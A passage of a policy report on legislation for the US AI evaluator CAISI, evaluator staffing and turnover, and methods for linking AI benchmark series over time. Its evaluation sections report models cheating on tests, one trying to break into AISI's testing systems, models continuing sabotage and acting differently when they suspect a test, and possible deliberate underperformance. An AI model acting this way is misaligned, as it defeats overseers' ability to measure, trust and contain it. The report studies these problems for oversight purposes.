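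S. 2938 would end its programme after seven years "unless renewed by Congress". It would also require the Energy Secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it every year with new test data. The department would have 90 days to start the programme, so the first plan could draw on about nine months of testing at most. The early plan would still be useful because Congress would have a proposal about six years before the programme ends. The bill does not authorize appropriations.

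The sunset clause in S. 2938 ends "the program" after seven years but does not mention developers' duty to take part in it. The law would then still require companies to take part in a closed programme and forbid them to release a large model unless they did. A court would probably find that the duty had no effect, since nobody can join a programme that does not exist. But the ban on release would remain in the statute, which would give developers a reason to press Congress to renew the programme or repeal the rest.

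Of the four texts, only S. 3952 would give CAISI a legal basis without an end date. Republican Senators Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn and Democratic Senators Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper introduced it in February 2026 as the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. Its section on the center authorizes no specific amount of money, and its confidentiality rules would last as long as the center.

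S. 3952 would make the office permanent, but its weakness is that it does not order the office to benchmark AI systems over time. The office could assess AI systems, but its mission is to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices. A separate testbed programme, run by NIST and the Department of Energy, would have the stronger duty to develop "automated and reproducible tests". That programme, and with it much of the measurement under the bill, would end after seven years.

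| | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft | S. 2938 | S. 3952 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Center in NIST | Center in the Commerce Department | Programme in the Department of Energy | Center in NIST, with a separate testbed programme |
| Authorized money | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029, plus fees | None | None in the section on the center |
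| Access to developers' models | Voluntary | Voluntary testing; separate transparency and audit duties | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Repeated measurement | Benchmarks "over time", inside the duty to define covered systems | Duty to monitor trends | Systematic test data, with yearly updates to Congress | Reproducible tests, mainly in the testbed programme |
| End date if enacted on 31 March 2027 | 31 March 2032 | 31 March 2030 | 31 March 2034 | None for the center; 31 March 2034 for the testbeds |
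| Yearly rounds before the end date | Four or five | Two or three | Six or seven | No limit for the center; the testbeds could start as late as March 2028 |

### What has happened to the bills since June

H.R. 9363 has stalled since the committee vote. As of mid-November, the American Institute of Physics' page on the bill, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), listed no action after 25 June.

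Civil-society groups, labour groups and Democrats objected to a clause in the Great American AI Act draft that would override many state AI laws, while some Republicans thought the regulation itself would harm innovation, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The draft's sponsors then began moving parts of it separately. On 23 July, they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they described as part of the same framework (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

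Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In early September, the bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Later that month, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until the House had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026).

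The Senate referred S. 2938 and S. 3952 to its Commerce Committee on introduction. Like the House bills, they will expire if they are not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but the bills will need new committee votes, giving members a chance to change the funding, the hiring limit and the end dates before any of these provisions binds CAISI.

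### Evaluators elsewhere

Outside the United States, most evaluators also began with an executive decision, but the European Union and South Korea have since given the work a basis in legislation. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, demand access to general-purpose AI models. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute but does not set its budget.

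| Evaluator | Legal basis | Set term | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: CAISI | Commerce Department decision | None | Up to $10 million appropriated for fiscal 2026, plus about $5 million of a loan |
| United Kingdom: AISI | Government decision; part of the technology department | None | £66 million a year; more than three times CAISI's staff |
| European Union: AI Office | Commission decision of January 2024; powers under the EU AI Act | None | More than 140 staff planned in 2024 |
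| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Government decision, launched in November 2024 | None for the office; initial money for five years | C$50 million over the five years |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Government decision of February 2024; housed in a public IT agency | None | Funded and staffed through its host agency |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Opened in November 2024 in a state research institute; the AI Basic Act now provides for it | None | Funded and staffed through its host institute |

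Canada's initial funding began in the 2024–25 budget year and runs out in March 2029 unless the government extends it. This gives the Canadian office a deadline much like an expiring authorization of appropriations. The European office has the strongest legal position, because ending its powers over AI models would require a change to EU law. But its staff and budget still depend on the Commission's annual decisions.

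Press reports differ on the gap between British and American funding. Transformer wrote that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding, while the Associated Press story on ABC News put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The difference comes mostly from whether CAISI's total includes the loan. AISI has put its funding at £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. That is 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million with the loan and 8.8 times its $10 million appropriation alone.

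The higher ratio better reflects CAISI's regular budget, while the lower ratio better reflects what it can spend this year. If Congress appropriated the full $20 million in H.R. 9363, CAISI would have a little under a quarter of AISI's funding. With the $100 million in the Great American AI Act draft, CAISI would have slightly more funding than AISI for three years.

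## How short mandates and small budgets affect staff

A bigger budget helps an evaluator only if the evaluator can hire and keep specialists. An end date makes both harder, because managers cannot promise work beyond it. CAISI has never had an end date, but it has still lost directors and staff, mostly for political reasons.

### From an end date to an empty desk

The end date affects how long a job a manager can offer. If H.R. 9363 became law on 31 March 2027, a specialist who joined at the start could expect five years of work, but one who joined in October 2029 could expect only two and a half. Under the three-year limit in the Great American AI Act draft, every post filled after March 2028 would have less than two years to run. NIST would outlast the center, so it could still offer permanent civil-service jobs, but it could not promise that those jobs would still involve testing AI.

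Short posts suit academics on leave and others who can return to an old job, as well as young researchers who can move easily. They are less attractive to an experienced engineer who would have to give up company shares and move a family. Security vetting can further shorten the useful part of a post. According to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the common levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest level at least ten. A foreign specialist on a two-year contract might therefore leave before qualifying for classified work.

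New staff need time to learn the tests, the software and the agreements with developers. If that takes six months, and people spend their last six months looking for another job, a two-year post provides one year of undivided work and a five-year post provides four.

Staff have good reason to look for other jobs well before their mandate expires, since even a widely supported law can lapse, as the chemical-security law did. An AI specialist who waited for the renewal vote could be out of work the next day. Those with the best outside offers can leave first, and each departure adds to the remaining staff's workload, which gives them another reason to leave.

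Some of what staff know is not written down. An archive can hold every score and setting but omit why a tester threw out a run, which task has a scoring flaw, or whom to call at a company when access fails. A successor can ask a colleague about these things unless the whole team has left, as happened when the Office of Technology Assessment closed.

### Hiring tools and how each ends

Ordinary government hiring is slow and ties pay to grade, so evaluators use several exceptions.

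| Tool | What it offers | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| US term appointment | A civil-service job for more than one year, normally up to four | On a date set in advance |
| US special authority for technical experts | Faster hiring and higher pay | The power to make new appointments can itself expire |
| US secondment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | A specialist on loan from a university, a non-profit or another government | After up to two years, with a possible extension of two more; the specialist returns to the home employer |
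| Fellowship | An outside researcher, often with outside funding | When the fellowship or its money runs out |
| UK permanent post with a technical allowance | A lasting job with pay well above the normal grade | When the person resigns, transfers or is made redundant |

NIST's existing power to hire "critical technical experts" has its own end date. According to a summary on congress.wiki, S. 3952 would extend it to 2035 and set research-security rules for temporary fellows from outside the government. The bill would thus make the center permanent, but the power to hire its most specialized staff would still expire. H.R. 9363 includes a similar power, apparently limited to 15 people, that would expire with the center.

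Fixed terms also make it easier to shrink an office, because managers can let contracts run out instead of dismissing people. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI research centre, used both methods in a restructuring. Its managers said more people would lose their jobs or not have their contracts renewed, according to the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*.

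AISI has more freedom in hiring than most British government offices. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, and it also uses secondments and consulting contracts. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, former AISI adviser Peter Wallich described a pilot of "Class Approvals", which speed up hiring but keep interviews and oversight. He also thought standard civil-service practices, such as hiding applicants' names and using uniform interview panels, could make rare technical talent harder to spot.

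### Two illustrations: attrition and a $10 million budget

If a share *a* of a team leaves each year, the share of the original team remaining after *T* years is (1 − *a*)^*T*. The table gives this share for three values of *a*.

| Years | 10% leave each year | 15% leave each year | 25% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% remain | 72% remain | 56% remain |
| 4 | 66% remain | 52% remain | 32% remain |
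| 5 | 59% remain | 44% remain | 24% remain |

The middle rate is the median for private service companies in the UK in 2021, according to the Institute for Government, a British think tank. The highest rate is close to that of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which recently lost about 89 people in a year and had 289 left, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). If nobody joined in the meantime, the laboratory lost 24% of its staff.

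If two people know how to run a test and decide independently whether to leave, the chance that at least one is still there after four years is 88% at the lowest turnover rate and 53% at the highest. An end date lowers these odds because it gives both people the same reason to leave at the same time. A team that lost 10% of its members a year for three years, and then 40% of those remaining in the fourth, would keep 44% of its original members.

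British pay gives a reasonable estimate of what a specialist costs to employ. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement from September 2026, lists a salary of £105,000 to £115,000 for the middle of its five pay levels. On a salary of £110,000, the employer would also pay £17,851 into a pension and about £15,750 in National Insurance, the British payroll tax. The total is about £143,600, or $191,000 at $1.33 to the pound.

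At that cost, CAISI's $10 million appropriation would pay for 52 specialists, with nothing left for computing, offices or support staff. If computing took $3 million, it would pay for 36. Each further $1 million spent on computing would reduce that number by about five. The actual number could well be lower, because senior US federal specialists can earn up to about $195,000 before benefits.

AISI's spending gives a lower estimate. It spends £66 million a year and has about 200 staff, which comes to £330,000 ($439,000) per person. At that rate, $10 million would support about 23 people, and only about half of AISI's staff are technical. But AISI's budget also covers large research grants, which a small testing office could do without.

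A team of 36 might put six specialists on each of six subjects, such as cyber attacks, biological risks and foreign models. If 25% of staff left each year, about two of each original six would remain after four years, compared with about four if 10% left each year. A small budget therefore makes a team depend more on a few individuals, even if people leave no faster than elsewhere.

### Departures from CAISI and NIST

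The American evaluator's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in early February 2025, soon after the change of president. Fortune (2025) reported that the director of NIST, the evaluator's parent agency, had left a month earlier, leaving both without a permanent head. Two weeks after Kelly's announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers, and described the evaluator as "gutted". The government's cuts at the time fell mainly on recent hires, who have few job protections and are common in a new office.

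CAISI kept testing models, so "gutted" turned out to be too strong. In mid-2026 Transformer wrote that CAISI was widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI. Transformer also wrote that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which would put CAISI at fewer than about 67 people.

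More layoffs came during the October 2025 shutdown. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the Commerce Department dismissed about 600 people according to a White House budget office filing, or about 440 according to a department official. Fewer than 40 of them worked at NIST, and a judge temporarily blocked the dismissals.

Accounts differ on why CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Collin Burns was still completing the hiring process when the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall instead. According to Transformer, the White House removed Burns partly because of its hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. If that is right, the episode may have discouraged other applicants, since many of the people best qualified to test AI models have worked for the companies that build them.

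Fall's departure may have been planned. A Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) cited reports that the White House had ousted both directors, but also wrote that Fall resigned. In July, the department expected to name a successor within weeks, but ABC News reported in November that there was still none almost four months later.

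An acting director can keep tests running but is less able to promise a recruit several years of work on them. CAISI's acting director, Arvind Raman, also runs all of NIST, and had held that job for only three weeks when Fall resigned.

NIST as a whole lost more than 700 positions in the first year of the second Trump administration, CyberScoop reported. Departures from its computer-security division included the head of the group responsible for security testing, validation and measurement, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Like AI evaluation, that group's work depends on people who know how to apply a test consistently.

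NIST checks whether commercial encryption products meet federal standards, and its backlog fell from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months in early 2026. David Hawes, who manages the programme, said this happened "in spite of the loss" of staff and that the queue would be shorter without that loss. Reviewers had long read hundreds of pages of documents by hand for each product, and automation can take over some of that reading. An AI evaluator could automate much of its routine testing in the same way, but it would still need people to notice when a test had stopped measuring what they intended.

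### Pay and retention at the British institute

AISI pays most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, £74,605 is civil-service base salary and the rest, almost half, is a technical allowance. The allowance lets AISI pay some specialists more than its director's starting salary of £100,000. But it does not count towards the employer's pension contribution. Leading AI companies can also offer far more than £145,000 in salary and shares.

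AISI has nevertheless grown quickly. It had just over 30 technical researchers in mid-2024 and, according to the annual report of its former parent department (DSIT, 2026), over 100 technical staff by March 2026. Roughly two-thirds of the team had therefore joined within two years, even if nobody had left. Growth can also hide high turnover, since an office that loses 25 people and hires 50 still looks healthy from outside. Markson (2026) reported in *Civil Service Statistics* that turnover across the British civil service fell to a five-year low in 2025–26.

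Turnover among AISI's leaders has been high. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced the founding director, Oliver Ilott, in 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026 and Henry de Zoete took over, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). By then, Ilott had become a senior official overseeing AI in the parent department. Because both former directors stayed in government, their successors could still consult them.

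The AI Security Institute's job advertisement for its director, *Director AISI*, asked for a non-binding commitment of at least three years. About a third of senior civil servants left or changed jobs in 2022–23, according to Civil Service World's *Proportion of officials leaving the civil service falls*. At that rate, only about 30% would still be in the same post after three years. But Wang (2025), in *Letter from the Director for Digital Strategy and Assurance*, reported a median tenure of 3.6 years in 24 senior digital posts, compared with 2.5 years across the civil service.

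AISI has no end date, but it has also faced political disruption. In July 2026, Andy Burnham's new government abolished the department that housed it and moved its work to a new one. According to Computer Weekly, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganization takes 12 months, long enough for about three generations of leading AI models.

### How much is due to the end date?

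Of the available cases, the chemical security programme comes closest to isolating the effect of an end date. Most of its staff stayed for more than a year after the law expired and left during the government-wide cuts of 2025. The end date alone did not make most staff leave quickly, probably because they had permanent jobs in a larger agency that could give them other work.

AI specialists might leave sooner than chemical inspectors because they have better outside offers. Comparing posts across institutes does not isolate the effect of contract length, because pay and the jobs themselves also differ. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards* post was permanent and paid £115,000, while The Alan Turing Institute advertised a two-year post at £45,505 to £51,465. If the Turing Institute attracted fewer experienced applicants, the lower pay could explain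 it as easily as the shorter contract.

Monthly resignation records would be more informative. Low pay should cause a fairly steady loss of staff, while competition from AI companies should cause more departures when those companies hire heavily. Departures for political reasons should cluster around elections, dismissals and reorganizations. If a mandate's end date affects resignations, they should rise as the date approaches and fall soon after a renewal.

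Until someone publishes such records, an end date probably does the most harm to recruiting experienced people and to keeping staff in the last year or two. Transformer suggested that the stability of H.R. 9363 might help CAISI attract talent. It might, especially in the first years, but a statute would not close the pay gap or stop a president from removing a director.

### What short tours are good for

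Some turnover is useful because AI changes so fast that a specialist who left a leading company five years ago may know little about how it now trains and protects its models. People on short tours bring newer knowledge.

Geoffrey Irving joined AISI from Google DeepMind in April 2024. About two years later, he announced in *Reflections on AISI* (naml.us) that he was leaving for family reasons. Within days of joining, he was checking the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. He soon helped start a team on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), which AISI later split into several teams. He planned to stay on as an adviser and help recruit new staff.

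But Irving's role also changed over those two years. At first, about 80% of his technical advising was on safety cases. By the end, about 80% was broad work across most of AISI's research teams. A one-year tour would have given AISI his specialist knowledge but little of that broader work.

Short tours suit testing models before release, trying to break their safeguards, designing new tests and giving ministers urgent advice. Temporary staff can finish such work and hand over a report or a piece of software. Training can also remain useful after the person who gave it leaves. A course that Wallich and a colleague developed at AISI reached more than 400 civil servants.

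Visiting staff are less suited to repeated measurement. If a different person runs a survey each year, small changes in wording or sampling can look like changes in public behaviour. The same problem arises when successive testers set up the same benchmark differently. Visitors can still improve these studies if they work alongside someone who ran the previous round.

Short tours also create conflicts of interest. A tester who expects to return to an AI company may be reluctant to criticize its models, or may learn a competitor's secrets while testing. Evaluators can avoid assigning such people to test models from the companies concerned, but an office with six specialists per subject may then have very few people left to do the test.

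## How a benchmark time series is kept comparable, and what breaks it

Even an evaluator with a stable staff cannot give AI systems the same test for ten years. Models improve until they answer nearly everything, questions leak, and the software around the tests changes. The evaluator has to replace parts of the test while the series is running, and each replacement adds some error. If the evaluator stops testing for too long, it may have nothing left to connect the new scores to the old ones.

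### Why AI tests wear out

Saturation is the most predictable problem, because fewer questions separate the models as they improve. METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the estimate was this uncertain because the model had nearly saturated the tasks, and too few of them were long enough to show its limit.

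Leaked questions raise scores without a gain in ability. Keeping a test private, as CAISI does with PortBench, reduces this risk but does not remove it, because testing a closed model means sending the questions to the developer's servers. For open models, METR uses only hosting companies that retain no data from its private tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

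Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and passes its commands to a computer. METR replaced its own test software with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AISI, and ran five models on the same tasks under both. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that the estimated horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0. Only GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o3, had significantly different task scores, both higher on the old software, so some of the other changes were probably noise. METR could make this comparison because both systems were still running. An office that changed its software during a closure would have to rebuild the old setup first.

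Models sometimes cheat, too. AISI built a monitor to catch cheating and revised it several times, but still treats its counts as lower bounds. In one cyber test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve by misconfiguring it, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. When an evaluator improves its cheating detector, newer models lose points for cheating that the old detector missed in earlier models. The evaluator can correct for this by running the new detector on old transcripts, if it kept them.

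### Two ways to link tests

Linking means putting scores from an old and a new test on one scale. Evaluators can do this with questions that appear in both tests or with models that have taken both. The simplest statistical model for this comes from school testing, where it is known as item response theory:

log-odds of success = model's ability − question's difficulty

Model ability and question difficulty are measured in logits. A model succeeds half the time on a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and 73% of the time on a question one logit easier.

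With shared questions, the evaluator reuses part of the old test in the new one. It estimates how hard those questions are, first from the old models' results and then from the new models'. The average difference between the estimates is the gap between the two scales, and subtracting it puts the new models on the old scale. The evaluator no longer needs to run the old models, but the shared questions must be hard enough to challenge the new models.

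With shared models, the evaluator runs old models on the new test. It already knows their ability on the old scale, so it can use their scores to work out how difficult the new questions are. All the questions can be new, which solves the problem of leaks. But the evaluator needs lasting access to the old models, including closed ones that their developers have retired. Very old models may also fail every question on a hard new test, and a score of zero, like a perfect score, gives little information about difficulty, so the best link is usually a model only slightly out of date.

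### How linking errors add up

Shared questions rarely keep exactly the same difficulty. One may leak, for example, while another becomes easier because the scaffold has a better search tool. If these shifts are independent and have a standard deviation of *s*, their average over *m* shared questions has a standard error of

*s* / √*m*

When an evaluator replaces the test repeatedly, it has to chain the links. The variances of independent errors add up, so after *k* links the standard error is

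√*k* · *s* / √*m*

With *s* = 0.3 logits and *m* = 20 questions, the error is 0.07 after one link and 0.15 after five. The table shows the error for other cases with *s* = 0.3.

| Links in the chain | 10 shared questions | 20 shared questions | 100 shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

With an error of 0.15 logits, a model with a true success rate of 50% could plausibly score anywhere from 43% to 57%. This hardly matters for capabilities that change quickly, such as apprentice-level cyber tasks, where AISI measured a rise in success of roughly 2 logits between early 2024 and late 2025. It matters more for a safeguard or a behaviour that changes by a few percentage points a year.

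Errors in the same direction are more dangerous because they don't average out. Suppose leaks make the shared questions 0.1 logits easier at every link. After five links, the series would overstate progress by 0.5 logits, enough to make a 50% success rate look like 62%. Adding more shared questions of the same kind would not reduce this error.

#### When the evaluator misses a round

The formula also shows how a pause affects the error. If half of a 40-question test becomes too easy each year, an evaluator that links every year has 20 useful shared questions each time, and its error after two years is 0.09. If it skips a year and makes one link across the two years, only 10 useful questions remain, but the error is again 0.09 because it needs only one link. In this example, skipping one round loses that year's measurement but doesn't increase the error. After three years, a single link would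 use five questions and have an error of 0.13, compared with 0.12 for yearly links. After four years, with two or three questions left, the error would be about 0.19, compared with 0.13. The real error would probably be higher, since questions have more time to leak during a long pause.

If no questions and no models overlap, the statistical link between the old and new results disappears. Suppose an office closes after a model scores 60% on its old test, then reopens with a new test on which a new model also scores 60%. The new model may be far stronger and the new test far harder, or both may be about the same as before. Adding the same number to the new model's ability and to the difficulty of every new question leaves the equation's predicted scores unchanged. Testing more new models on the new questions would not help. The office would need an old model that still runs, old questions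 that still challenge new models, or results from someone who had used both tests.

### METR rebuilds its series

METR published its original series in March 2025, covering models going back to 2019, and found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months. It rebuilt the series in January 2026 because the tasks were becoming too easy for the models. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

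METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the old series. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold, so METR kept their old scores and joined them to the new trend. METR ran the new tasks on an early GPT-4 and o1-preview before OpenAI withdrew them.

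After METR changed its test, its estimate of how long it takes for the length of task that models can finish to double stayed at 196 days over the long run, but fell from 165 to 131 days for models since 2023. Task length grows 4.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 165 days, and 6.9-fold if it doubles every 131. The estimate fell because METR revised its results for individual models. Those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. The confidence intervals for the 165-day and 131-day estimates overlap, so neither is clearly wrong. But a reader who compared 165 days in an old report with 131 days in a new one could mistake the change of test for faster progress.

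METR soon had to correct the rebuilt series. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) described a statistical mistake. Fixing it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but affected older models' less. As the tasks saturated, the results had become more sensitive to modelling choices. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

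*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November METR had new, harder tasks, on which public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. It estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days), compared with 89 days for models since 2024 in the January series. Because the tasks changed between the two estimates, the longer doubling time does not show that progress slowed.

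#### Human time as an anchor

METR can also connect its tests by timing skilled people on new tasks, which places those tasks on the same scale. In principle, this could join two tests that had no questions or AI models in common. But it is expensive for long tasks. In January, METR had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Growth in a series can speed up or slow down as models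 pass through such a range, even if their underlying ability grows steadily.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how errors in the human completion times affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be about 5 or 28 hours. An error that multiplies all the horizons equally leaves the doubling time unchanged. But if METR had used more skilled people for harder tasks, the error would grow with task length and distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

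These checks suggest that the METR series is better at showing how fast AI is improving than at showing exactly what a given model can do. The checks depended on METR releasing its data and code. If an evaluator publishes only a chart, outsiders cannot check which of its conclusions would hold under a different method.

### Epoch AI links through shared models

The research organization Epoch AI combines other people's tests instead of maintaining one large test. Its Epoch Capabilities Index covers 41 benchmarks and uses item response theory to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. Even if an old model and a new one have no benchmark in common, a chain of models between them can connect their scores.

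Since only differences matter in such a model, someone has to choose where the scale starts and how large a point is. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and planned to keep those scores roughly fixed as it added benchmarks, according to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The 20-point gap is therefore a convention and doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

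*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), the paper behind the index, found that estimated capability rose in a straight line over time, although its method used no information about dates. This is some evidence that the scale captures something real. However, the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of each step comes from the modelling assumptions, much as with IQ points. It also suggests that the faster progress since 2024 in both Epoch AI's and METR's series may come from a shared flaw in measurement, partly because people design benchmarks with current models in mind. If so, the agreement between the two series is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems.

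The index also depends on how much its parts overlap. Anthropic built an internal version from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. This version has so few connections to the public data that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*. This is true even though the two versions use the same method and many of the same models, so a government evaluator that reopened with entirely private tests could easily have the same problem.

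### The UK series and models that suspect a test

AISI's trends report of December 2025 is to become a regular publication, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The trends report shows that the time AISI's experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

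This measurement depends on the experts' skill as well as the safeguards. If AISI's team became more skilled between the two tests, the safeguards improved by more than 40-fold, and if its best people left, they improved by less. High turnover can therefore distort a safeguards series even when the records are complete. An evaluator could check for this by having its current team attack an older model again, if it still had access to one with its original safeguards.

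Since May 2026, AISI has also used its pre-release tests to track how easily overseers can monitor AI agents. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Models also often suspected they were being tested. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技.

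A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Using a stricter measure, Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test shaped one of its choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) noted that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complained that Anthropic had not reported how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

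Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it does not suspect a test and in 2% when it does. If it suspects a test in a third of runs, the evaluator measures a misbehaviour rate of 7.3%. If a later model has the same two rates but suspects a test in 96% of runs, the measured rate falls to 2.3%, and the series would show a large safety improvement that had not happened.

In tests published in April 2026, AISI examined whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.6 3%, but Opus 4.7 never did. That could be real progress, but AISI urged caution, partly because models were increasingly aware of being tested. This awareness affects capability scores less as long as models try their best, but a model that deliberately underperformed would distort those too.

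More realistic tests could make models less likely to suspect that they are being tested. But a more realistic test is also a new test, so the evaluator has to link it to the old one, ideally by running older models on both. The evaluator could also flag the runs in which a model voices suspicion and report them separately. This would miss unstated suspicion, and models may be most suspicious in the situations where they would otherwise misbehave.

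### Two gaps in official statistics

Government statisticians have much more experience with long series than AI evaluators do, but they still lose readings when funding lapses. The US unemployment rate comes from a monthly household survey that goes back to 1948. The autumn 2025 funding lapse stopped the interviews, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics decided not to collect the October data afterwards because people could not reliably recall their work and job search in a particular week. October 2025 was the first month missing in the survey's history. During the 16-day shutdown of October 2013, interviewers started about a week late but still completed the survey.

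The series could continue because the survey's sample overlaps from month to month. Households take part for four months, drop out for eight and return for another four, so normally three quarters of the sample also took part the month before. Half of the November 2025 sample had also taken part in September. The bureau adjusted its weighting for the missing October data and warned that November's figures were somewhat less precise than usual. As first published, unemployment rose from 4.4% in September to 4.6% in November, but nobody knows how much of the rise came in October.

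The bureau did recover October's job numbers from its separate survey of employers, because companies keep payroll records. An AI evaluator could similarly test open-weight models after a gap, but it could not go back and run a missed survey of AI use, just as the bureau could not go back and conduct its household interviews.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test of American pupils, has had a much longer gap. Its long-term trend version has measured reading and mathematics at ages 9, 13 and 17 since the early 1970s, but the last completed round for 17-year-olds was in 2012. The pandemic stopped the next one in 2020, and in February 2025 the Education Department told states that it would not fund the round planned for that spring. The law governing NAEP requires trend tests at all three ages, but that requirement did not guarantee funding.

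NAEP keeps its trend questions secret so that it can reuse them, and when it modernized the test in 2004, it gave the old and new versions to comparable groups of pupils in the same year. A future round could therefore probably return to the old scale, but there would still be no results for 17-year-olds from the missing years, including the period just before and after the pandemic's school closures. AI evaluators have less time to resume a broken series, because AI models can outgrow a test in a year or two, while the reading ability of 17-year-olds changes slowly enough for questions from 2012 to remain useful.

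### Could private evaluators carry the series?

METR and Epoch AI maintain longer public series than CAISI does. They don't need a legislature to renew their mandate, and they kept publishing results on American models while CAISI's assessments stopped. They still depend partly on government work, since METR now runs its tests on AISI's open-source software, which others could maintain if AISI closed.

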